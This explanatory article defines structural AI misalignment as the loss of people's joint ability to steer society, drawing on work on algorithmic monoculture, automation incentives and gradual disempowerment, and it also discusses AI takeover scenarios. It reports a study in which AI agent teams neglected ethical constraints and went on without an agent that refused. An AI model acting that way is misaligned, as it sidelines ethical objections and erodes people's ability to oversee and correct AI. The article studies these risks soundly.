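# Structural AI misalignment defined as the loss of humanity's collective ability to steer society

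## Alignment of one AI system and alignment of a whole society

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to do what the people they should serve want. The word first described a single machine and whoever gives it orders. Researchers have since applied it to larger things: a team of AI agents, a labour market, a state. Structural misalignment is a failure at the largest of these scales, a failure of society as a system, and it can occur even when each AI in that society does what its user asked. One proposed definition of it turns on whether people can still steer their society. (The adjective has a second use. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, mean that language models pick up coercion and hard bargaining from human texts, which puts the fault inside the model.)

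### One system and its operator

The best-known narrow definition comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he calls a system aligned with its operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants." This definition concerns the system's intent, not its competence. If an assistant buys apples because it mistakenly believes its employer prefers them to oranges, Christiano still counts it as aligned. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he described a misaligned system as one that is not trying to do what we want.

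Christiano admits that "what H wants" is ambiguous. It could mean H's instructions, the intention behind them, or H's preferences, interests or values, and these can differ. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) also describe three steps at which alignment can fail. The operator has to work out what she wants, she has to convey it to the system, and the system has to turn it into the right actions. In one of their examples, a man named Ted builds software to screen job applications. He leaves race out of the data because he wants no racial bias, but the software infers race from names and addresses anyway. This is clearly a failure, and it is easy to recognise because anyone who wonders whether the software is misaligned can ask Ted.

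Korinek and Balwit call this first relation direct alignment. They contrast it with social alignment, which holds when an AI system pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account everybody it affects. In their second example, Mark runs a social network and wants users to stay on it for as long as possible. His recommendation system achieves this, but political polarisation rises sharply, and Mark carries on after finding out. The system is aligned with Mark, but the damage is what economists call an externality, an effect on people who never agreed to it and are not compensated for it.

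Mark at least knows about the damage and could stop it. The harder cases are those in which nobody stands where Mark stands.

### Two firms and one hiring algorithm

Hiring is a small example of this. The set-up comes from *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), but the numbers here are invented to keep the arithmetic short.

Suppose two firms each have one job to fill, and the same three people apply to both. One applicant is strong and the other two are equally weak. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest person on its list who is still available. A firm can have its own recruiters rank the applicants, in which case the strong applicant comes first with probability 2/3, and second or third with probability 1/6 each. Or it can buy a ranking from the only vendor on the market, whose algorithm puts her first with probability 3/4, and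 second or third with probability 1/8 each. The algorithm is more accurate, but firms that both buy its ranking receive the same list, including any mistakes, while separate teams of recruiters make their mistakes independently.

The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the strong applicant.

| | Rival uses recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses recruiters | 45.8% | 42.7% |
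| Firm uses the algorithm | 51.0% | 43.8% |

Buying the algorithm improves a firm's chance of hiring the strong applicant whatever its rival does, so both firms buy it. Each then has a 43.8 percent chance, down from 45.8 percent before the algorithm came on the market, because the strong applicant goes without a job more often. When both firms use the algorithm's list, she goes without a job whenever it ranks her last, which happens one time in eight. When the firms use separate recruiters, she goes without one only if the first firm passes her over (one in three) and the second firm's recruiters then prefer the remaining weak applicant (one in four), which happens one time in twelve.

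Nothing malfunctioned here. Each firm asked for the best available applicant, and each got a tool that finds her more often than its own staff could. The best joint result comes when exactly one firm buys the algorithm, and she finds a job about 94 percent of the time. But the other firm then has to accept the 42.7 percent, which it has no reason to do.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved more generally that for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt to their joint loss, provided two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in either ranking must still be better on average than the second. Second, the firm that hires later must do better when its rival chose by the less accurate method. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everybody's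 journey slower.

How much this matters in real labour markets is a separate question, and later authors are not very worried about it. In the small case above, the loss disappears once the algorithm ranks the strong applicant first more than five times in six. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives a tight bound on the loss in a related model and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that welfare can improve drastically when firms consider that others see the same scores, instead of just following the scores. Raghavan himself has since argued, with Hedden in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), that the main objections to shared algorithms are weaker than critics suppose. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one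 however firms rank them. A single algorithm that combined many different ones could also do at least as well as the variety it replaced, though it is unclear whether anyone could build it in practice.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from real employers in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. They obtained about 4 million applications to 156 employers that screened applicants with algorithms from the same vendor, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. Among people who applied to ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4 percent from all ten, which is more than independent decisions would produce. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below one in a thousand, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. The researchers found no such excess when they ran the same test on an earlier experiment,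 in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The correlation therefore seems to come from the shared vendor, and presumably no employer intended it. The data don't show whether anyone stayed out of work as a result, which is what matters to Hedden and Raghavan.

The hiring case therefore supports a logical point better than it justifies alarm. Even if every firm's AI does what the firm wants, it does not follow that the firms, let alone everyone else, get a result they want.

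### Why alignment does not add up

The stakes are higher when the shared consequence is people's income. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models N competing firms, each of which saves an amount *s* on every task it hands from a worker to an AI system. The displaced worker then spends less, which costs the whole sector an amount *ℓ* in sales. Competition spreads this loss evenly, so the firm that automated bears only *ℓ*/N of it. Each firm therefore automates whenever *s* is greater than *ℓ*/N, although the firms together gain only if *s* is greater than *ℓ*. With ten firms, a saving of 3 and a loss of 5, a firm gains 2.5 from each task it automates (3 minus its 0.5 share of the loss). Once all ten have automated, each is worse off by 2 per task (3 minus 5), and the workers have lost their wages as well.

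Every firm in this model foresees the outcome but automates anyway, because automating is more profitable whatever the others do. A promise to hold back would not bind anyone. Of the remedies Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas examine, only a tax on each automated task removes the problem completely, and no single firm can levy a tax. Much of this depends on the assumption that displaced workers do not recover all their lost income. If they do recover it, the gap between each firm's interest and the firms' joint interest closes, and if they move into better-paid work, firms automate too little.

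The alignment of individual AI agents can also fail to carry over to a team of them, even inside a single organisation without competitors. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared single agents with teams of agents built from the same model (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*). They used 12 tasks in which business goals, such as raising a regional bank's profits, conflicted with ethical ones. The teams did better on the business goals but followed Anthropic's published ethical principles for its models less closely. With Claude Opus 4.1, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher than the team on a seven-point ethics scale, or 2.27 points higher excluding cases in which an AI declined the task.

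The transcripts give some idea of how this happens. Agents with a narrow share of the work lost track of constraints on the whole task, and when one agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and went on without it. Because the researchers chose tasks with a built-in conflict, the scores are weak evidence of how often ordinary teams behave this way.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, found something similar with opinions. They repeatedly told agents what the rest of the group thought and asked each one to pick a side. Depending on the model and the topic, if a large enough majority started with the view that the agents would not normally favour, the group could settle on that view and stay there. In that experiment, "aligned" means only that an agent keeps to its default opinion.

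Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, concludes that alignment does not compose, meaning that people have to establish it again for each model, for the group of models, and for that group among human institutions. He concedes that none of the experiments with agents shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand, so a sceptic can always reply that they were misaligned. The hiring case answers that reply better because the tool does what its owner wants by construction. The sceptic would have to blame the owners for wanting the wrong thing. Korinek and Balwit observe that a perfectly altruistic operator would solve the social problem, but few firms have such an operator.

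Self-interested parts don't always make a bad whole. When one company's AI takes customers from another, it harms the rival, but most societies allow this because consumers benefit. A bad result also doesn't prove misalignment. Großmann points out that an aligned system can do harm by accident, and that if people decide what they intended only after seeing the outcome, they can call almost any failure misaligned. He wants people to set the target in advance, which is reasonable for Ted's software.

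### Whom to ask about a society

A company that makes an AI system can write down how the system should behave. OpenAI does this in its public Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for model behaviour. No one is in a position to do this for a whole society. Constitutions and laws limit what people may do, but they leave most of a society's direction open, and the millions of people who live under them want different things.

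Even when each member of a society has consistent preferences, the society as a whole may not. Suppose three voters rank three policies. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so none of the three is the group's best policy. Condorcet noticed this in 1785. Kenneth Arrow generalized the problem in 1950, showing that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into a social ranking meets a short list of modest conditions, unless it copies one person's ranking.

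Korinek and Balwit respond by asking for only a partial ranking of outcomes. People may agree that A is better than both B and C without agreeing on how B compares with C, and a socially aligned AI system then has to respect only the rankings they agree on. That seems sensible, and it still rules out some outcomes, such as human extinction, which nearly everybody wants to avoid. But Korinek and Balwit expect agreement to shrink as the group grows, which leaves the least guidance at the scale of a whole society or of humanity. Großmann also notes that AI systems can influence the preferences by which people will later judge them.

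The hiring case looks less clear in this light. Kleinberg and Raghavan measure social welfare as the total quality of the people the firms hire, which is the employers' view. Both jobs are filled with or without the shared algorithm, but using it lowers the strong applicant's chance of a job from 91.7 to 87.5 percent and raises each weak applicant's chance from 54.2 to 56.3 percent. The firms did not choose this outcome and would both like to undo it. Whether it is bad for society depends on how much weight we give the two weak applicants.

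Writers usually try to settle such questions with one of three standards. Under a preference standard, a society goes well to the extent that people get what they want, or what they would want if better informed. Under a welfare standard, it goes well to the extent that people's lives go well, given some rule for weighing one life against another, such as adding up everyone's welfare or giving priority to the worst-off. Under a standard of democratic will, it goes well to the extent that its results match what citizens decide through a fair process.

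Each of these standards requires an answer to the question "what is good for people?" before anyone can apply it. The preference standard equates the good with getting what one wants, so anyone using it must decide whether to count wants shaped by an advertiser or a chatbot. A welfare standard requires both an account of a good life and the weighing rule. The democratic standard is attractive because it leaves the question to the citizens, but it still requires them to reach an answer, and the three voters above never do.

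Two people who cannot agree on any of this could still look at the same labour market or country and try to determine whether humans can still change its course.

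## Defining misalignment as lost human power to steer society

Under the control-based definition, a society is structurally misaligned when its people have lost steering capacity, their joint ability to notice where society is heading, choose another direction and bring the change about. Several writers on AI risk hold parts of this view, but no single text sets out all of it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed part, an account of what control is, in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They complain that even people who write at length about losing control to AI do not first define control.

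### Setting goals and achieving them

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of states, that someone wants. Under this definition, nobody controls a lottery by hoping to win it, because a win would be luck, and humanity does not control the sunrise, because it happens whatever people do. What is attainable changes over time, and landing on the moon was once out of reach.

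This definition concerns what people can get done, whereas control usually means control over something, such as a machine. Having a resource does not guarantee that people can use it to meet their needs. People can therefore lose control without any AI gaining it, for example if AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms the courts. They can also keep control of what they care about without directing every machine.

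Control in this sense has four requirements, which Chin and colleagues draw largely from cybernetics, the study of how machines, organisms and organisations regulate themselves. A delivery company, for example, must first be able to set goals and replace them when they fail, so if a road closes, it sends the parcels another way or cancels the delivery. Second, it needs a working control loop, in which it senses what is happening, decides what to do, intervenes, and senses again. Third, it needs enough capacity to meet disturbances, which Ross Ashby, an early cyberneticist, called requisite variety. The company can cope with losing one truck, but if an earthquake stops most of its drivers, it has lost control of its deliveries. Fourth, its parts must work toward the same goals. If a driver steals his cargo, the company loses control of its goals even though the driver may be in perfect control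 of his own.

A system's capacity matters only to the extent that the system will use it. A heater powerful enough for a blizzard does not keep an office warm if someone has capped its output to save fuel. The requirements can also conflict. For example, a company that ties its drivers closely to its goals leaves them less freedom to deal with surprises.

Nobody meets all four requirements perfectly, so control is a matter of degree. It is also relative to a goal. Chin and colleagues express this with a function *f*(*g*, *s*) that returns "yes" if *g* is a plausible goal and *s* is a system that would reliably achieve it. Someone controls *g* if *f*(*g*, *s*) is "yes" for at least one system *s* available to them. A person, company or country can therefore control one goal but not another.

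### Control by humanity as a whole

Chin and colleagues accept that humanity has no central authority or explicit objectives, and that nobody designed its control loop. Its goals emerge from the way billions of people argue, trade and imitate one another. They take control at this scale to mean the collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine what future humanity lives in. Their example of the loop working is the response to ozone depletion. People noticed that CFC emissions were thinning the ozone layer, agreed to ban CFCs and carried out the bans, and the layer has been gradually recovering.

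Humanity could lose the ability to set goals by giving it away. Chin and colleagues point to "AI successionists", who are open to AI replacing humanity, and to Way of the Future, a 2015 attempt to found a religion around an AI godhead. They concede that some of these movements may not have lasted long, and there is little evidence that such ideas could win over a whole society. Deadlock is a more familiar danger. A parliament that cannot find a majority for any bill has stopped setting goals, and governments negotiating a treaty can also get stuck.

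The control loop can fail at any of its steps. Sensing can fail in hiring when employers share an algorithm. Each employer sees only its own rejections, so it cannot tell from them that some people are being rejected by every employer that uses the algorithm. Chin and colleagues use war to illustrate the deciding and intervening steps. They know of no evidence that AI has yet pushed humanity towards conflict, but autonomous weapons have reportedly been used in Libya and Ukraine. They argue that AI, unlike earlier weapons, affects what armies decide to do as well as what they can do.

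Humanity has long relied on variety to cope with disturbances, because different institutions tend to fail for unrelated reasons. Chin and colleagues fear that dependence on a few similar AI models will remove this protection. By one estimate, three companies supplied 88 percent of the business market for access to language models in late 2025, so a blind spot in one model could cause the same mistake in many places at once. People might still be able to respond to such a failure, however. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators dealt with a similar worry by imposing heavier requirements on the banks whose failure would do the most damage. Chin and colleagues suggest that obligations on AI companies could similarly rise with their importance.

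Parts of society can also work against society as a whole. Recommendation systems help determine which ideas reach people, and many select for engagement. Chin and colleagues cite a 2023 field experiment by Gauthier and colleagues on about 5,000 users of X. Switching on the site's algorithmic feed moved users' political attitudes towards conservative positions, and the shift remained after they went back to a chronological feed. The experiment is good evidence that a feed can change opinions. Chin and colleagues also claim that such feeds could move humanity away from the ideals it would choose for itself. That is harder to show, because a chronological feed also selects what people see.

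### Influence that people cannot regain

Chin and colleagues put most weight on whether people can recover from a failure, because loss of control is common. People miss trains, companies damage goods and governments lose elections, and the term "misaligned" would be useless if it applied to every society where such things happen.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent human disempowerment as the loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of regaining it. Neither dependence on AI nor a temporary handover meets this definition. A country that gives its tax administration to AI systems has not permanently lost control as long as it can change their objectives, replace them or take the work back. To avoid disempowerment, people need a practical way to challenge decisions and revise the arrangements,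 but they don't need to approve every action or understand every component.

No disaster has to come first. People could be numerous and prosperous, and parliaments could keep their formal powers, after their decisions had stopped making a difference. Sienicki and Sienicki reserve a separate term for such cases when they add up existential risk, the risk of permanently destroying or drastically curtailing humanity's future potential:

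total risk = *p* × (1 − *Q*) + *r*

Here *p* is the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, *Q* is the probability that humanity avoids every kind of permanent loss if that catastrophe happens, and *r* is the probability of a permanent loss without one. Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates, but an example with invented numbers illustrates why *r* matters. If *p* is 10 percent, *Q* is 90 percent and *r* is 3 percent, the total probability of permanent loss is 4 percent, and an analysis of catastrophes alone would miss three quarters of it.

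It is hard to establish that a loss is permanent because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, a failure to recover by some date does not show that recovery is impossible. Anyone who claims that a loss is irreversible has to explain why the realistic ways to recover will remain unavailable.

"Disempowerment" can also mean several different things, which the philosopher Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates:

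- Domination is illegitimate power over people, which lets AI systems make them do what they otherwise would not. A basketball coach has power over the players as well, but with their consent and for their benefit, so he does not dominate them.
- Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build a good life, for instance because they can no longer get food and shelter or form social connections.
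- Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

The control-based definition mainly concerns disenfranchisement, which can happen without anyone going hungry or taking orders from AI. Bales imagines humans keeping most of Earth's resources and running a flourishing society there, while AI systems use the rest of the galaxy to build a far larger civilisation. In this scenario, humans have no say in most of what happens.

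Disenfranchisement differs slightly from lost steering capacity. If one human dictator shaped civilisation by whim, humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because a human would still be making the decisions. But steering capacity is a joint ability, and most people under that dictator would not share in it. Bales is also writing about AI systems seizing power, though he guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably and regards the likelihood of takeover as unsettled.

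### Where control and results come apart

The rival, outcome-based definition judges a society by its results, measured by some standard such as preferences or welfare. The table compares the two.

| | Good results | Bad results |
|---|---|---|
| People can steer | Aligned on both definitions | Misaligned only on the outcome-based definition |
| People cannot steer | Misaligned only on the control-based definition | Misaligned on both definitions |

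The layoff model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas shows how a steerable society can do badly. Suppose a country's legislature could pass the tax on automated tasks that would solve the firms' problem, but keeps declining to. The country is then misaligned under the outcome-based definition, but under the control-based definition it is making a mistake it can still correct, as humanity was before the CFC bans. The outcome theorist's main complaint is that the power to steer may not be worth much if people keep steering badly.

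Another of Bales's cases, a mixed civilisation in which AI systems exert most of the control, can be adapted to describe an unsteerable society that does well. He suggests that this arrangement, once it existed, might even be just if the AI systems had moral status and had more influence because there were more of them. Suppose the humans in it also live long, healthy lives and get most of what they want. An outcome theorist would have no objection. A control theorist would call the society misaligned from the day people lost the ability to change it, however well things went afterwards. The control theorist can compare it to an office whose thermostat has broken in mild weather, where everyone is comfortable but nothing is keeping the temperature steady.

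Bales adds that even if such a society would be just once it existed, that does not mean people should want it when deciding whether to create it. This narrows the disagreement, because one could use the control-based definition to decide what to build without holding that every society humans cannot steer is bad.

### How neutral the definition is

The control-based definition is attractive partly because it seems to require no agreement on what is good. Even if humanity has no coherent objective, as Sornette and colleagues argue, a socialist and a libertarian who want very different tax rates can still agree on whether their country is able to change the rate.

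An essay from the research organisation Forethought takes a similar approach with "viatopia", a good intermediate state for society. It compares society to adventurers lost in the wilderness, who may not know where they should end up but can know that they should move to higher ground. However, the essay restricts the destination by defining viatopia as a state "on track for a near-best future". The control-based definition has no such requirement, so a steerable society could be heading towards any future, good or bad.

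The definition's other advantage, though a limited one, is that people can identify the failure before the harm arrives. The Titanic could have stayed afloat with four watertight compartments open, but the iceberg opened five, so the crew could no longer save the ship even while it was still afloat. Someone who defines misalignment by its outcomes would also have called the situation terrible at that moment, by counting expected harm. Saying that the crew could not save the ship also requires predicting what would happen if they tried. Still, it can be easier to tell whether people could change course than to forecast everything that will happen if they don't. This advantage shrinks if the definition also requires the loss to be permanent.

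The claim to neutrality is open to more serious doubt. The phrase "reliably achieve those goals" already refers to goals, and a society will usually control some of them and not others. If a country could still change its speed limits and school holidays but could no longer change its military policy or switch off its largest AI systems, most people would say that it had lost control of what matters, and they would be ranking goals. Even a formal measure has to start from somebody's goals. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), the index of a person's lost power depends on what she wanted at the outset.

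Chin and colleagues also bring in judgements about which goals are good. They count setting self-defeating goals, such as a drunk person deciding to drive home, as a partial loss of control. They worry about people replacing productive goals with worse ones, and they describe humanity's control loop as ideally working towards "betterment". If every bad goal counts as a loss of control, a society that can steer itself can never do badly by its own choice, and much of the difference between the two definitions disappears.

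A defender can avoid this by counting a goal as a loss of control only when it damages the person's or society's own higher goals, or the ability to set goals later. The drunk driver would still count as having lost control, since he presumably wants to stay alive, but a society that knowingly accepts a worse climate in return for cheap fuel would not, provided it can change its mind. This seems the best available reading, but it requires an account of a society's higher goals, which nobody has written.

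A definition based only on capacity can also miss some disempowerment. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studies individual users of Anthropic's Claude and calls a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. This kind of disempowerment "concerns outcomes, not capacities." In the paper's example, someone who wants to protect a forest is short of time and asks an AI to draft her comment on a plan to clear it, and the draft misstates her position. She could have written the comment herself, so she has lost no capacity. The outcomes are her own beliefs, judgements and actions, not the fate of the forest, so a person can be fully empowered in a world that goes against her values. If AI drafts misstated a whole population's positions, every citizen could still object,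 but the objections that reached the government would be wrong. In control theory terms, the society's sensing would have failed even though no individual had lost any ability.

Defining a society as in control when its members set its goals through an inclusive and fair process, whatever they then decide, doesn't remove the difficulty either. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) accepts that a system may count as aligned on such an account while people still disagree about values, but argues that agreement on procedure leaves other sources of misalignment in place. In the terms of Chin and colleagues, a society can set its goals fairly and still lack the information or the capacity to achieve them.

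Choosing control as the standard is a value judgement. Suppose a society decides, after a long and fair debate, to hand its major decisions to AI systems permanently. Under the control-based definition, the result is misaligned because people can no longer steer their society, even though they chose this outcome. Someone who thinks a society may bind itself in this way will disagree, even if they accept all the same facts.

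Bales notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control over society differs from the loss of democratic control, and he mostly leaves open which kinds of disempowerment are bad. Sienicki and Sienicki concede that their definition involves normative judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests they represent.

The definition is neutral about many particular goals, but it treats the ability to change them as valuable. People who disagree about goals have a reason to accept it, since each side keeps a chance of prevailing later. That reason is strongest for people who are unsure of their goals or are losing the argument. People who are certain they are right, and whose side is winning, may prefer to make the present course permanent.

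## How the gradual disempowerment argument uses lost influence

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people might lose the capacity to steer society without any AI seizing power or betraying anyone. AI only has to become a better or cheaper substitute for people in one role after another, until people have little influence left over the economy, culture and the state. The paper contrasts this with the more familiar scenario of a sudden takeover. Kulveit and colleagues condensed the argument for a machine-learning conference the same year, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

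### Six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build the argument from six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems are fairly well aligned with people today, in that they broadly produce what people want. Nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems aligned explicitly, through acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
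3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, people lose both explicit and implicit influence, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can make it worse in the others.
6. If they all become more misaligned together, people will probably end up disempowered, with no meaningful ability to command resources or influence outcomes. Eventually they may be unable even to keep themselves alive. This would be an existential catastrophe.

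In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) accepts almost all of this but objects to the opening claim. He thinks existing institutions often serve people terribly and get away with it because modern economies produce such a large surplus. If he is right, people have less protection than the paper assumes, because they depend on a surplus that something else could start to compete for.

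The argument relies mainly on the difference between explicit and implicit influence. People use explicit influence deliberately, through votes, purchases and strikes. They have implicit influence without trying, because institutions need them. A government that wants a strong army needs healthy recruits, a company that wants sales needs customers with wages, and a ruler who wants to crush a protest needs soldiers willing to fire on it. All of them therefore have a reason to keep people fed, educated and reasonably content, even if nobody asks them to. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that people underrate this influence because no society has ever been without it.

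In practice, the influence people exert deliberately is hard to separate from the influence they have because they are needed. A strike is deliberate, but it works only because the employer needs the strikers. A boycott works only while the boycotters account for a good part of the firm's sales. If AI takes over the work and most of the spending, people can still strike and boycott, but they will achieve much less.

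The same reasoning applies to culture. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an otherwise sceptical online essay, calls it a great point that cultures have so far had to keep their members economically productive, and therefore alive. If AI systems made human labour obsolete, cultures would no longer have to do this, and some could spread even though they were bad for people.

### A state that does not need its citizens' taxes

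Taxes are the clearest example of implicit influence and how it might disappear. Most governments get most of their revenue from people working, by taxing wages, the things workers buy, and the profits of firms that employ them. This gives a government reasons to look after its citizens apart from kindness or elections. Schools and hospitals raise future revenue, and so does letting people move freely and start businesses. Taxpayers also have bargaining power. If the government treats them badly enough, they can work less, hide their income or leave, so it may lose less money by giving them a say.

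If AI did most of the work, the government would tax the profits of AI companies instead, and its revenue would no longer depend on whether citizens are healthy, educated or willing to cooperate. Schools would become an expense rather than an investment. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that such a state would have little incentive to keep its citizens represented. AI systems could also replace much of the police and army, as well as the officials who might have leaked a document or refused an unlawful order. Elections could go on, but the government would risk much less by ignoring them.

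Political scientists call a country a rentier state when its government gets most of its revenue from sources such as oil instead of taxes on its own people. Kulveit and colleagues use these states as a precedent for citizens losing influence, because governments that need little from their citizens tend to be less accountable to them.

The comparison with oil states is useful but imperfect. Norway was already a democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one, so established institutions can outlast a change in how the state is funded, at least for half a century. The comparison also understates the risk, because an oil state still needs soldiers, doctors and engineers, even if it hires many of them abroad, and a state with capable AI might not. Unlike oil revenue in many countries, AI profits go first to private owners. Those owners would pay the tax and could gain the bargaining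 power that wage earners had lost, in which case some people would gain influence while most lost it.

Mowshowitz doubts that people's influence over the state depends crucially on the taxes they pay. He recalls Mitt Romney's remarks in the 2012 US presidential campaign about the 47 percent of Americans who paid no income tax but could still vote. In his view, ordinary people have influence because of what they could do if the powerful ignored them, such as not turning up for work. The argument can still hold despite this objection, since states need people for more than taxes.

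David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, made this need central to the case in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He argues that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them, and that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Countries that educated their people and gave them political power built better armies and more productive economies. Once AI does the economic work and the fighting, he expects competition to stop favouring such countries.

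This history is probably too simple. India adopted universal suffrage in 1950, when most of its people could not read, so military and industrial competition cannot fully explain democracy. The argument requires only the weaker and more plausible claim that it is harder to mistreat people whose work you need.

### Remedies that move the burden

The state could replace lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that remedies of this kind shift the burden from one domain to another. A worker has some hold over her employer as well as a vote. If she lives on a state payment, she has only her vote and whatever public opinion can do, so her whole income depends on how well the state serves people like her, just when it has lost many of its own reasons to do so. Meanwhile, the companies that pay the tax have the money to lobby against it and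 influence public opinion about it.

The same is true of the tax on automated tasks in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's layoff model. The tax solves the firms' problem only if a legislature still wants to pass it and can.

Duvenaud adds that state payments could set people against one another. At present, a neighbour who creates wealth usually takes nothing from anyone else. If everyone lived on a share of a fixed sum, one group could get more only if another got less, and he compares the recipients to baby birds cheeping for the same food. The government would have to decide whose way of life deserved more support, so people would have a reason to argue that others' deserved less. He concedes that the sum might not be fixed, since people could campaign together for a larger one.

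The state may be able to handle a burden that is shifted to it. Welfare states have redistributed income for generations, and a country with healthy politics could probably do the same with AI profits. The warning is most useful as a reply to people who think redistribution means they don't need to worry about politics. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures including indicators of declining human influence and AI delegates to represent people, but they think nobody yet has a plausible plan for stopping the process.

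### Getting what one wants and having a say

In their first footnote, Kulveit and colleagues define alignment as satisfying what humans want. By this outcome-based definition, a government is aligned if its citizens get what they want from it, whoever or whatever makes the decisions. But their argument ends in a catastrophe where people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, which is much closer to the control-based definition.

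The difference does not matter for most of the argument, where influence appears only as a cause. Institutions give people roughly what they want because people have influence over them, and may stop when people lose that influence. The difference does matter in what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, where people lose their influence but stay prosperous and may even grow much richer. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet even their basic needs. The paper applies this distinction to the economy, culture and the state.

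People can get richer and lose influence at the same time, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose people do all the spending today, a total of 100. Later the economy is a hundred times larger and total spending is 10,000, but people's income has only doubled, to 200, and AI-run businesses spend the rest. If the prices of manufactured goods have not changed, people can buy twice as many of them. But people now account for only 2 percent of all spending, so firms have little reason to care what they want. People also get a smaller share of anything in fixed supply, such as land. If every buyer spends a tenth of its budget on land, people get all of it today, but later they spend 20 out of a total of 1,000 and get 2 percent.

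Duvenaud expects events to happen in roughly this order. Goods and services get cheaper and better, and people may live comfortably for a long time while the machine economy grows. Then some basic resource, perhaps land or power, becomes scarce. By then, a government might regard it as decadent to use an acre of land to keep ten or a hundred people alive when the same resources could run millions of artificial minds. He thinks people may lose the competition for political power well before then.

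Under the footnote, a prosperous society whose people have lost their influence over it remains aligned as long as they get what they want. Many people want a say in how their society runs and would count losing it as a bad result, but they might mind the loss less than they enjoyed the prosperity. Under the final claim, the same society has already suffered much of the catastrophe, and it will have suffered all of it once people can neither regain their influence nor command resources in any meaningful way.

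In the conclusion, losing power is therefore enough for catastrophe. The abstract describes an existential catastrophe that comes about through "the permanent disempowerment of humanity", without adding that people must also be miserable. However, the reasons for this conclusion are almost all about results. They are reasons to expect that people without influence will eventually stop getting what they want. A reader convinced that AI-run institutions would serve people well forever could still accept that people had lost their influence, but the six claims would give her no reason to think this terrible. She would need a separate argument that influence is worth having for its own sake.

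Wiblin similarly asked Duvenaud whether disempowerment is bad because it is bad for humans or because it wastes the future. Duvenaud thinks the answers are basically the same. In his view, what is good depends on what people have in their heads, so the safest course is for something like existing humans to keep deciding. If they concluded that the best future contained mostly other kinds of beings, they could still choose to build it. Wiblin replied that a future humans did not choose might still be good if some things are good whatever humans believe, or if the preferences of AI systems also count.

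Duvenaud reasonably called a world in which humans die but their desires are ultimately fulfilled "a really weird corner case", but this does not address the prosperous version of disempowerment, in which nobody dies. He argues for control as insurance for people who don't know how things will turn out or what they will later value.

### Whether it is enough for each AI to serve its user

Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual AI systems would not be enough to prevent disempowerment. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagrees and has debated them on online forums, including in the comments on Mowshowitz's review.

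Suppose researchers have solved the technical problem, so anyone can cheaply have an AI that faithfully serves them. Shareholders, board members and voters generally want to keep their power. They can ask their AIs how a proposed change to a company or government would affect them, and vote against it if they would lose control. Self-interest is enough, so they don't have to coordinate or care about humanity. If a few organisations drift out of human control anyway, courts and governments can deal with them. Greenblatt worries that some people will use AI to seize power from others, but he considers this a different threat that needs different remedies.

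The authors reply that institutions, not individuals, develop and deploy most AI systems. An AI that faithfully serves a company or a ministry will promote that institution's growth and survival, and institutions fit human interests less well than they seem to. Greenblatt assumes that the people at the top are really in charge, but the authors think that even chief executives and prime ministers spend much of their time doing what their institutions require.

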